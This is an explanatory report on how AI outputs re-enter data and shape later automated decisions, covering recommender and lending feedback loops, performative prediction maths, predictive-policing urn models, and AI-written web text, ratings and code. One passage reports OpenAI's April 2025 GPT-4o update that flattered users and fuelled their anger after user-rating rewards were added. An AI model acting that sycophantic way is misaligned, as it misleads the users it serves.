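# How AI outputs shape later automated actions through training data and feedback loops

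## How an AI output can affect a later decision without acting

Most AI systems get their behaviour from data, and some of that data exists only because of an earlier AI system's output. A ranking program orders articles, and the order affects which ones readers click. A credit model turns an applicant down, and the bank never finds out whether that person would have repaid. A language model writes an answer, and a developer uses it as an example when building the next model. Each of these outputs changes what is recorded, and a later system that learns from those records, or only reads them, may behave differently as a result.

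An AI output influences a later automated action indirectly when it affects that action through recorded, collected or learned data, rather than by being carried out. An output has a direct effect when a person or system acts on it, as when an exchange fills a trading program's order or a nurse responds to a monitor's alarm. One output can have both effects. When a bank's credit model rejects an applicant, the direct effect is that the applicant doesn't get the loan, and the indirect effect begins with the bank losing a data point. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of research on models that change what they predict, point out that a bank's later data may eventually include only the loans it approved, and the next credit model has to learn from those.

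Direct effects are usually easier to trace than indirect ones because there is usually a specific time, a log entry and someone responsible for the decision. An indirect effect may appear months later in software that another company runs.

### Training and logged behaviour

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Retraining means fitting the model again, or updating it, on newer data. Companies do this because tastes, prices and topics change.

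For a system that ranks or recommends, a training example consists of a person, an item and what the person did with it. The company collects these examples by logging what its users do. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked at Pinterest, a site where people collect images, for the feature that suggests images similar to the one on screen. Each result in a logged session had a label for what the user had done with it: only had it on the page, enlarged it, clicked it, stayed on the linked site for a long time, or saved it. In one version of the system, the engineers then kept each image the user had engaged with and the two ranked just before it, assuming the user had probably seen those two. An image that the existing system had left off the list could not become a training example.

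Some companies now rely almost entirely on such logs. When the social network X released the code for its feed in January 2026, the trade outlet PPC Land reported, citing the documentation, that X had removed every hand-engineered feature from the system. A model now estimates relevance from each user's history of likes, replies, shares and other interactions.

### A news ranker and an advertising program

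A hypothetical news site shows every reader a list of twenty articles, and its ranker puts stories from a small regional paper in fifteenth place. Regardless of the article, 10 in 100 readers click the first item and 1 in 100 click the fifteenth. Over a month, the paper's stories appear 100,000 times and get 1,000 clicks. They would have gotten 10,000 at the top of the list.

At the end of the month the site retrains its ranker. The log shows a click rate of 1 per cent for the paper, so the new ranker predicts few clicks for it and keeps its stories near the bottom. The site also sells a popularity score for each source, computed from the same clicks. An advertising program at another company reads these scores and buys space only next to sources above a threshold. The paper's score falls below the threshold, so the program stops buying space next to it.

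It is hard to identify the decision that made the paper lose its advertising. The first ranker ordered a list, and readers clicked what was at the top. The retraining job fitted the log accurately, the score was a correct count, and the advertising program applied its rule. The site may have switched off the first ranker by then, and that ranker never exchanged a message with the advertising program.

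The 1 per cent is a correct count, but it was misinterpreted as a measure of what readers want. It includes the position effect, which is the extra clicks an item gets because of where it appears, whatever its quality. Pinterest's engineers had the same problem and divided the clicks an image received by the clicks an average image would have received in the same positions. For the regional paper, that gives 1,000 divided by 1,000, which is exactly average. But the correction requires a record of the positions, and the advertising program has only the score. The correction also doesn't help with a source that the ranker never showed, because its actual and expected clicks are both zero.

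Part of the case is a feedback loop, a chain in which a system's outputs change the data that it, or a later system, learns from or reads. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes a recommender as a cycle with three stages: the company collects data from users, a model learns from the data, and the model serves results to users, which affects what they do next. The advertising program is outside this cycle. It never ranks an article, and it doesn't need to learn anything because it can use a fixed threshold. Someone who checks only whether a system's outputs return to the same system will miss the advertising program.

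At Pinterest, a ranking model appears to have distorted the data used to train its successor. When the team trained its first ranking model, the logs held users' reactions to results that no such model had ordered. The model raised users' propensity to save and click results by over 30 per cent. Over the following months, the logs filled up with reactions to images that this model had ranked highly. The team then trained a new model with the same features on the latest data and could not beat the old one. Liu and colleagues suspected that the training examples no longer resembled the full range of images that the model had to rank. They set aside a small share of requests for a random selection of images in random order and trained on the reactions to those. The resulting models did better, although they had far less data to learn from. This is a company's account of its own system, and it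 gives no figures for that last comparison. Still, the improvement supports the team's explanation, because it is difficult to see why less data, and data from worse results, would have helped if the old model had not been distorting the log.

The distortion can also build up. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) explains that the ratings a recommender collects at any step depend on the data from every earlier step, because those data determined what it recommended. In the paper's toy example, a film recommender that follows its own running estimates ends up treating two users with different preferences as if they had the same ones. A recommender that suggests films at random avoids this mistake.

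### Fine-tuning, reward and models that learn from models

Developers of language models first train a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's account of a faulty ChatGPT update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the later stages. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen set of examples, in this case ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, the developers' scoring signals give the answer a rating, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely.

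When an existing model writes the examples used to train another model, the first is usually called the teacher and the second the student. The teacher only answers questions, but its habits may still reappear in the student.

AI outputs can also affect later ones through the reward used in training. For an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, so reactions to earlier answers helped determine which later answers were rewarded. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check, with user feedback "likely amplifying the shift". This account shows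 that reactions to a model's outputs can feed into later training, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

### Influence without intent, and influence that helps

An AI output can affect a later decision without anyone planning it. A program that predicts clicks contains nothing about another company's advertising budget, and the people who built it may never have heard of that company's advertising program.

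The influence need not be harmful either. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that alerts drivers to an imminent collision. If the alert works well, the driver brakes and avoids the crash, which makes the algorithm's prediction false. The alert also changes the algorithm's own data, since fewer of the situations it flags now end in a crash. This is auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. A crash predictor trained only on summer data will do badly on snowy winter roads, but that shift is not auto-induced, because winter would have come without the predictor.

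Krueger and colleagues judge such a shift by whether it serves the system's purpose. A collision alert that leads to fewer collisions does. A news recommender is meant to predict the interests of the readers it has, so it fails if its click predictions become more accurate because it has driven away the readers who were hard to predict.

An AI output can make later training data misleading even when its effect is good. On roads where drivers heed the alert, the log will contain many dangerous approaches that ended safely. If a developer retrains on that log and leaves out the warnings and the braking, the new model may rate those approaches as harmless. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same pattern in hospitals, where a model predicts that a patient will soon return, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The prediction changed the relation between the patient's characteristics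 and the outcome by prompting that care.

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that evokes behaviour which makes it come true, and he observed that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof of having been right. In Fybish and Susnjak's version, a bank's scoring model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank responds by charging a higher interest rate, and the higher rate helps cause the default. This is an example of what researchers now call performative prediction.

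*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) proposes a counterfactual test for telling a prophecy that fulfilled itself from one that was right all along: would the outcome have been different if the belief had been different? If the regional paper's stories are dull, they would have drawn few clicks for any position they were given, and the ranker correctly predicted their unpopularity. If they would have done well at the top, the ranker caused the unpopularity recorded in the log that its successor used. The click count alone cannot distinguish the two cases, and Biggs stresses that the people involved are naturally prone to assume that the belief followed the facts.

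### What there is to find out

Anyone managing indirect influence, or judging someone else's claim to have managed it, needs to ask whether a route exists from the output to the later action, how strong the influence along that route is, and whether anyone outside the developer can check.

Tracing how an AI output affects a later decision requires following the data, including through parts of a system that people don't usually think of as learning. Pinterest had a component that restored results with a good record of past engagement whenever they dropped out of the list. Liu and colleagues note that this component could keep a result in the list indefinitely, even after the program that first proposed it had stopped doing so.

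The strength of an output's influence is harder to measure, because it depends on what would have happened without the output. It also depends heavily on how many choices the system influenced. The simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lets users pick items on their own as well as from recommendations, and a reader who types in the regional paper's address adds a visit to the data that no ranker caused. The standard way to measure such effects is an A/B test, in which a company gives some users the new version and the rest the old one, but the loop can distort the results. At Pinterest, the component that memorised past engagement could in principle learn from successes in the test group and apply them to the comparison group, which would make the difference look smaller than it was. A later Pinterest paper, *TransAct* (2023), reports that a new ranking model brought a larger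 gain once all users had it than it had in the experiment. The paper attributes this to users responding to better suggestions with more clicks and saves, which then became training data. Pinterest counts that loop as a benefit, which it was by the company's own measure, engagement. The paper adds that such loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually.

The law so far makes developers, rather than outsiders, responsible for checking these effects. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's site, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. It requires their developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. This wording fits a system whose outputs return to it, but it fits the advertising program poorly because that program uses another company's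 score and may not learn at all. Published code gives outsiders some help. X's release shows that logged engagement feeds its ranker, but tracing the effect on one newspaper would also require the logs. The regional paper can count its own visitors, but it would need the site to run a comparison and publish the result to learn where its stories ranked and how many readers would have clicked them higher up the list.

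## Listing the routes from outputs back into data

The search for indirect influence starts with a list of a system's outputs, which is usually longer than people expect. A lender's scoring model produces scores, and the lender uses them to reject applicants, set interest rates and explain its refusals. Each of these leaves a record somewhere. For every output, whoever draws up the list asks four questions:

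1. Who stores it? The answer may include logs, backups, published pages and the files of outside suppliers.
2. Who reads it? Programs count as readers, and so do people whose work later enters a dataset.
3. What does the reader learn from it? A developer may retrain a model on it, while a simpler program may only compare it with a threshold.
4. Which automated decision uses the result?

If nobody knows who reads an output, the list should record that, because leaving the row out would suggest that nobody reads it. The decision in the last answer also produces outputs, so the same questions apply to them. In practice, the tracing stops when a decision is too minor to matter or a company won't answer.

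The table below applies the questions to a hypothetical lender. The lender reports repayments to a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories and turns them into credit scores.

| Output | Who stores it | Who reads it | What the reader learns | Automated decision that uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rejection | The lender | The lender's retraining program | Nothing about whether the applicant would have repaid | The next model's approvals |
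| An interest rate | The lender | The lender's retraining program | Whether borrowers repaid at that rate | The next model's risk scores |
| A loan | The lender and the credit bureau | Other lenders | An updated credit score | Other lenders' approvals |
| The reasons for a refusal | The applicant | Later applicants and websites that advise them | Which details raise a score | The lender's decision on their applications |
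| The risk score | A database that the whole company can open | A marketing program | Nothing, because it applies a fixed threshold | Which customers get a credit card offer |

The rejection is the easiest row to miss because the lender never collected repayment data for the rejected applicant, so a search of its records can't find any.

### Five feedback loops

A standard classification helps find the rows that a first attempt leaves out. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) break an automated decision into steps. A person enters the system, and the system measures some of that person's characteristics, called features. A model turns the features into a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. An outcome follows, which the developer may add to the training data. Pagan and colleagues name five loops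 according to what the decision changes.

In a sampling feedback loop, the system's decisions change who uses it. Speech recognition products such as Amazon's Alexa have worked worse for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, its developer receives recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers.

An individual feedback loop changes the person, as when a news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions, while a feature feedback loop changes only the measurement of the person. For example, when a site changes how often it suggests a type of video, the recorded time someone spends watching that type changes even if their interests don't.

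In what Pagan and colleagues call an ML (machine learning) model feedback loop, the decision determines which examples reach the training data. A hiring program gets skills data on the people the company hired, and a program that predicts crime gets reports from the neighbourhoods that police patrolled. There is no such loop if the same examples would have arrived whatever the decision was. In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes the outcome before anyone records it, as when a high interest rate helps cause a default. Pagan and colleagues count this as a loop only if someone later uses the outcome, for example to retrain the model.

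They note that lending can contain all five, so the lender's table is missing two rows. One is for people who stop applying because the lender keeps refusing people like them, which would be a sampling loop. The other is for the loan's effect on the borrower. Someone who uses it to buy a van and start a delivery business has become more able to repay, which is an individual loop.

The row about reasons for refusal describes what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop, in which people respond strategically to the decision rule. An applicant might open several lines of credit to look better on paper without being any more able to repay. They admit that it is often hard to tell whether such a response has changed the person or only the measurement. This matters to the lender because the model should give a higher score to someone who has become a better risk.

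The loops also damage data in different ways. Sampling and model loops leave people out of the data, while feature and outcome loops can make the recorded numbers a worse guide to the people they describe. An individual loop changes the people themselves, though the data may still describe them accurately.

A loop can also make data better. Pagan and colleagues simulated a site with 1,000 users, in which one group was less interested than the other in the item that the site recommends. In one run, the site began by underestimating one group's interest, and the error faded as the site recorded what those users clicked. In another run, users who didn't get the recommendation left, and the newcomers who replaced them tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. The researchers chose the rules that produced these results, so the simulation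 shows that both outcomes are possible but not how common either is.

The classification covers the examples in 24 papers, most of them about fairness. Every loop in it returns to the system that made the decision. The classification has no category for the marketing program in the table.

### Readers that the owner doesn't know about

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had already described programs like that one in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). The paper calls them undeclared consumers, meaning systems that use a model's output as an input without the model owner's knowledge. They appear because a model writes its predictions to a file or log that other teams can open, and engineers with a deadline use the most convenient signal they can find.

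An undeclared consumer can get worse results even when the model improves. Suppose the lender's model overstates risk, so that people with a score of 8 per cent default only 5 per cent of the time. The marketing team finds by trial and error that a cut-off of 8 per cent brings in good customers. Then the scoring team corrects its model. The marketing program keeps its cut-off and starts sending offers to people who default 8 per cent of the time. Marketing doesn't know why its offers now reach riskier people, and the scoring team is unaware of the problem.

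Sculley and colleagues also describe hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other only through their effects on the world. One program might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving the first changes how people click on the reviews, which changes the second program's training data. The two systems can belong to rival companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's stock-prediction model changes what the firm buys, which can move the prices that another firm's model learns from.

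These routes call for different searches. To find undeclared consumers, the list-maker can ask every team what data its programs read and check who has opened the file. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, which would force readers to identify themselves. They observe that a compiler can list which pieces of code depend on each other, but that comparable tools for data were far less common. These methods won't find a hidden loop, because the systems in it don't read each other's files. To find one, the list-maker has to ask which other systems act on the same customers, prices or pages.

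### Text that models add to the web

Text, images and code from generative models have further routes back into data because people can publish and reuse them. The most familiar route is the public web. A model writes an article, someone posts it, and a developer collects the page as training data for another model.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10 per cent of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 per cent.

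The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers have used for training data. Pew Research Center ran their text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). According to its description of its methods, Pew counted any page scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI. The 10 per cent therefore includes pages that people wrote and AI edited. Pew chose the threshold to match the results of a commercial detector from the company that makes Open Pangram.

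The detector is accurate enough to show a trend across thousands of pages, but not to establish who wrote any one of them. It flagged about 1 per cent of pages from 2021 and 2022, when there was very little AI text to find. If it still wrongly flags 1 per cent of human pages, that accounts for about one of the ten percentage points. Old pages can't be used to measure how often the detector passes AI text as human. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through the commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96 per cent of them. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both classify most pages as human. Two detectors that each flagged a random 5 per cent of pages would agree about 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.61.

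The 35 per cent figure is less reliable because it rests on at most about 1,500 pages. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in a crawl carry a date, and those pages may differ from the rest. Pew Research Center notes that a separate study using the Internet Archive found the same percentage for newly published websites, which gives the figure some support.

Neither number is the share of AI text in any model's training data, because developers choose and filter what they collect. In the 2026 samples, about 9 per cent of pages on .com addresses showed signs of AI, compared with about 1 per cent on .edu and .gov addresses. A developer who adds only recent commercial pages to an old dataset will take in far more AI text than the 10 per cent figure suggests.

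### Answers, ratings and the people who give them

A model's answers can also reach a later model through the developer's own records. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that OpenAI uses conversations from its consumer plans for training unless the user opts out. Those conversations contain ChatGPT's words as well as the user's.

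Other answers become preference data, or records of which answers people judged better. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI has contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to improve its models. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, the contractor reads a user's request, compares four answers from ChatGPT, scores each from 1 to 7, and explains the choice in writing. Contractors score only answers that an existing model wrote, so if all four share a habit, the scores can't favour an answer without it. Another model processes the conversations first to remove personal information, so its mistakes affect what the contractor reads.

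Some developers replace the human judge with a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. If the grader overrates long answers, training on its scores rewards every model for writing them. A list of routes should therefore include the grader as a separate source of outputs.

A dataset labelled "human" may also contain a model's judgements. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that firms working for OpenAI have dismissed contractors who used AI to do their rating work. According to an internal document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught. The evidence comes from leaked documents and a few anonymous workers, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

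The firms have trouble detecting it. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, which the internal rules describe as unreliable, so they look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. One trainer, called "Alice" in HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews by *New Scientist*, said that only careless people get caught, because a chatbot will avoid the usual signs if asked. Another trainer had used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job catching others who did. Mercor, which supplies contractors for OpenAI's projects, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Its statement doesn't cover what happens to the ratings that person has already submitted, which are what matter for a later model.

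Researchers who pay people online for written answers have the same problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written answers this way, 44 had noticed answers from language models. The true number is probably higher, because 60 per cent of those with more than five years' experience had noticed them. Six of the 44 kept the answers in their data with no special treatment. Since 38 of the 100 had collected answers to train models, some of this text may well have ended up in training sets.

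One version of the problem, AI agents completing surveys on their own, still appears to be small. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found very little sign of such agents on most platforms, although chatbots appeared to have completed 16 per cent of the surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The result doesn't show how many human participants copy answers from a chatbot.

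Ratings are harder to check for AI use than written answers, because a score of 5 out of 7 has no style to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing workers with each other. The company that ordered the ratings has language models rate the same items, then measures how far the workers agree with one another beyond what the models' ratings would predict. If the workers all copied from a chatbot, the chatbot's ratings would explain their agreement, so any agreement left over suggests that people used some judgment of their own. The check presumably works best when the company's models resemble the ones the workers used.

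### Code that models write

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase by May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that a spokesperson put the share at 70 to 90 per cent in January 2026, and that Claude Code was writing about 90 per cent of its own code.

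Such code can influence a later model in two ways. First, developers train models on public code, and a study cited by Fortune estimated that AI had written about 29 per cent of the Python functions that US users put on the code-sharing site GitHub. Second, AI-written code can run inside the system that prepares the training data. Suppose Claude writes a filter that discards web pages with too many spelling mistakes. Running the filter is a direct effect of Claude's output, and the indirect effect is that the next model is trained on less text by people writing in a second language.

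Anthropic's 80 per cent figure is the company's own count across its whole codebase, and it is a poor measure of influence on later models. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic itself considers lines of code an imperfect measure that almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The location of the code matters more than its quantity, since one line in a data filter can affect later models more than a thousand lines in an internal website. Anthropic's engineers also still direct and review the work. A useful list would name the programs that select, clean or score training data, and record who or what wrote each one.

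### Pages and notes that a model reads while it works

An output can change a later decision without any retraining. Many AI assistants search the web while answering a question and add the pages they find to the model's input, a technique called retrieval. A page that one model wrote can therefore affect another model's answer hours later.

Saved notes work in a similar way. Some assistants keep a memory of facts about each user and read it at the start of later conversations. Suppose someone asks for a lentil recipe, and the assistant saves a note that the person is vegetarian. Three months later, a shopping program reads the note and leaves meat off the weekly order. The model hasn't changed, so comparing versions of it or searching its training data won't reveal the cause. Deleting the note stops the influence, which is much easier than removing something a model learned in training.

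Notes can also enter the training route. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI's contractors sometimes saw a summary of the assistant's memory, including the user's location, alongside the requests they read. If that summary is wrong, a contractor may give a high score to an answer that fits the summary but not the user.

### How a list goes wrong

A company's list tends to include only the routes that its own records cover. The hypothetical lender buys credit scores from the bureau and treats them as outside information. But the bureau computed those scores partly from loans the lender itself approved, so some of the lender's past decisions come back to it as another company's data. Rating work has a similar gap. According to Punto Informatico, a recruitment agency called Crossing Hurdles finds contractors, Mercor pays them, and OpenAI receives the ratings. A list based on OpenAI's own files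 would show a score and perhaps a worker's number, but not a chatbot the worker had open in another window.

Copies cause a different error because they can make one source look like several. In *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, Kumari (2026) gives the example of a website that tests a gadget and publishes a review. An AI system summarises the review, a second site turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third site rewrites the guide. An assistant that later searches the web finds several pages that agree, although only one person tested the gadget. If the reviewer got the battery life wrong, all of the pages may repeat the error. Details can also change as they are passed on. Kumari's article dates Pew's figures for .com and .org pages to July 2026, whereas Bestvater and colleagues had averaged them over several months. Anyone listing the routes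 has to trace each page back to whoever made the original observation, which is possible only if a record of the source survives the rewriting.

A route can seem to have no effect because the effect is delayed. The lender approves a loan in January, the borrower stops paying in September, and the lender retrains its model the following March. An auditor who checks in June of the first year will find no effect. Fybish and Susnjak note that a loop's effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time, and Sculley and colleagues warn that this may happen when a company rarely updates its models. Each row of the list therefore needs an estimate of how long the output takes to reach the later decision. A saved note may take seconds, but a web page takes at least as long as a developer needs to collect it, train a model and release that model. By then the model that wrote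 the page may no longer be in use, so the list must also record which version produced each output.

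## Working out whether a loop fades, settles or runs away

When a system's outputs return to its training data, their effect may shrink over several rounds until it no longer matters, settle at some level, or keep growing until it hits a limit. Which of these happens depends on how much the model changes the data and how much retraining on that data changes the model.

Economists debated a version of this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that a published economic forecast changes economic activity and so invalidates itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, gave in 1954. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's vote share and voters react to it. A forecast of 0 per cent can't be too high, and a forecast of 100 per cent can't be too low. If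 the actual share changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast in that range must come true even after publication. The argument proves that such a forecast exists, but not that a company will reach it by retraining.

### From a model to the data it produces

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) study retraining. They write θ (theta) for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for how often each kind of case appears in the data once someone uses that model. D is called the distribution map. Standard machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

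The loss, ℓ(z; θ), is the penalty that model θ receives for its prediction on a single case z. The performative risk, PR(θ), is the average loss of θ on D(θ), which means on the data that θ itself produces. Perdomo and colleagues then define two kinds of good model:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that the stable model produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
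- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with every model scored on its own data.

The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Each case has a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. μ (mu) is the bias without any model, and ε (epsilon) is the strength of the feedback. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

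With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a coin with X = +1 lands heads 70 per cent of the time if nobody makes a forecast. A forecaster who learns from those results sets θ to 0.2 and predicts 70 per cent. But the forecast adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the probability, so the coin now lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Retraining on the new results gives θ = 0.25, and the next round gives 0.2625. Each increase in θ is a quarter of the one before, so θ settles at μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267.

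The stable model differs from the optimal one. For this coin, the performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = +1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Once the model is stable, monitoring shows nothing wrong. The predictions match the results, retraining on new data produces the same model, and the error is lower than at the start. But the forecast itself accounts for 6.7 of the 76.7 percentage points, and someone who sees only the results can't tell this coin from one that would land heads 76.7 per cent of the time without any forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them.

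The optimal model would look worse to anyone monitoring it, because it predicts a 90 per cent chance of heads but the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time. It has the lowest loss of the three models because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin the most lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Suppose that heads means a loan default and that half of borrowers have X = +1. The optimal model raises their default rate from 70 to 80 per cent and lowers the other group's from 30 to 20 per cent. Total defaults stay the same, but the gap between the groups grows from 40 to 60 points.

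Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the data as they are, from steering, which changes the data into something easier to predict. On the data from the stable model, θ = 0.4 has an average loss of 0.197, while the stable model has 0.179. A company that tested θ = 0.4 on existing data would reject it, because the model's advantage appears only after deployment. Ordinary retraining also moves away from it, from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.275 and back towards 0.267. A learner that tries out models and keeps whichever scores best in use could end up steering without anyone planning it. Researchers use the term "performative power" for how far a platform can steer people.

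### When retraining converges

The coin settles because its feedback is weak. To state this for models in general, Perdomo and colleagues need a measure of how strongly the data respond. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W, on the left-hand side, is the earth mover's distance, the average distance the data points would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models' parameters. If ε is 0, the model has no effect on its data.

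The theorem also uses two properties of the loss. The slope of the loss determines the direction and size of the correction that training makes to θ.

- The loss is β-smooth if changing a data point by one unit changes that slope by at most β (and changing θ by one unit does too).
- It is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. The slope then grows by at least γ for every unit that θ moves away from its best value.

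Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. If θ changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε. This changes the slope by at most εβ, so the best θ for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the model closer to the stable point. After k rounds, its distance from that point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.25, which matches the shrinking steps above.

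None of the conditions can be dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the result is 0 whenever θ is at least ½ and 1 whenever θ is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, much as drivers might crowd whichever road was last forecast to be empty. In another case the loss is linear, so it has no curvature, and retraining can alternate between 1 and −1 however small ε is. When ε is at or above γ/β, retraining may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

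Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good model. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable and an optimal model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that L is often so large that the bound is uninformative. They construct a problem in which the data point always equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β and γ at 1 and ε at 0.75, retraining takes θ from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56 and on towards 0. The performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and on towards 0, which is the worst value possible here. Each new model has a lower loss than the old one on the current data, but deploying it changes the data and raises the performative risk.

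That loss function is artificial, and the example doesn't show how often retraining does this in practice. It does show that convergence isn't evidence of quality. Miller and colleagues conclude that a company that wants the optimal model has to anticipate how the data will change in response to it, for instance by estimating the distribution map and using that estimate to choose a model.

### A loop that runs away

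Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and patrols create new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district. The officer finds a crime there with probability equal to the district's crime rate, λA or λB, and each crime found adds a ball of that district's colour.

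Let p be A's share of the balls and N their total number. The officer goes to A with probability p and finds a crime there with probability λA, which raises A's share. The same calculation for B gives the reduction. Together, the average daily change in p is

p(1 − p)(λA − λB)/(N + 1).

If A has even slightly more crime, its share of patrols is expected to grow from any value between 0 and 1, so it keeps growing until A has all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that with crime rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the officer ends up visiting only B. They say the goal is to patrol each district in proportion to its crime, which would give B about 52 per cent of patrols.

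If the rates are equal, the average change is zero, and early random draws determine where the shares settle. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle at any split. Starting with more balls keeps the result closer to the original shares. Either way, the police force doesn't learn that the districts have the same crime rate.

The result for 10 and 11 per cent describes where the process ends, but getting there could take a very long time because each new ball changes the shares less as the urn fills up. If both districts start with 100 balls, then, leaving chance aside, B needs about 200,000 balls before it receives twice as many visits as A. The change is much faster if a force retrains only on the latest period's records. The ratio of B's patrols to A's then grows by a factor of 1.1 at each retraining, and B has about 90 per cent of the patrols after 23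 rounds. How long a system keeps old data can therefore matter more in practice than whether the loop would eventually run away.

Sending every patrol to B is also a stable outcome, because all the new records then come from B and retraining on them changes nothing. A loop that has run away can therefore look as steady to someone monitoring it as the coin did at 0.267.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with drug crime data for Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled in 2016. The historical records held 609 incidents for the district with the most and 7 for a randomly chosen one. Estimates based on public health surveys put drug use in the two districts much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. If patrols were allocated in proportion to those estimates, the first district would receive 61 per cent of them. It received 100 per cent in the simulation, which removed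 1 per cent of the urn's balls each day to imitate a limited memory.

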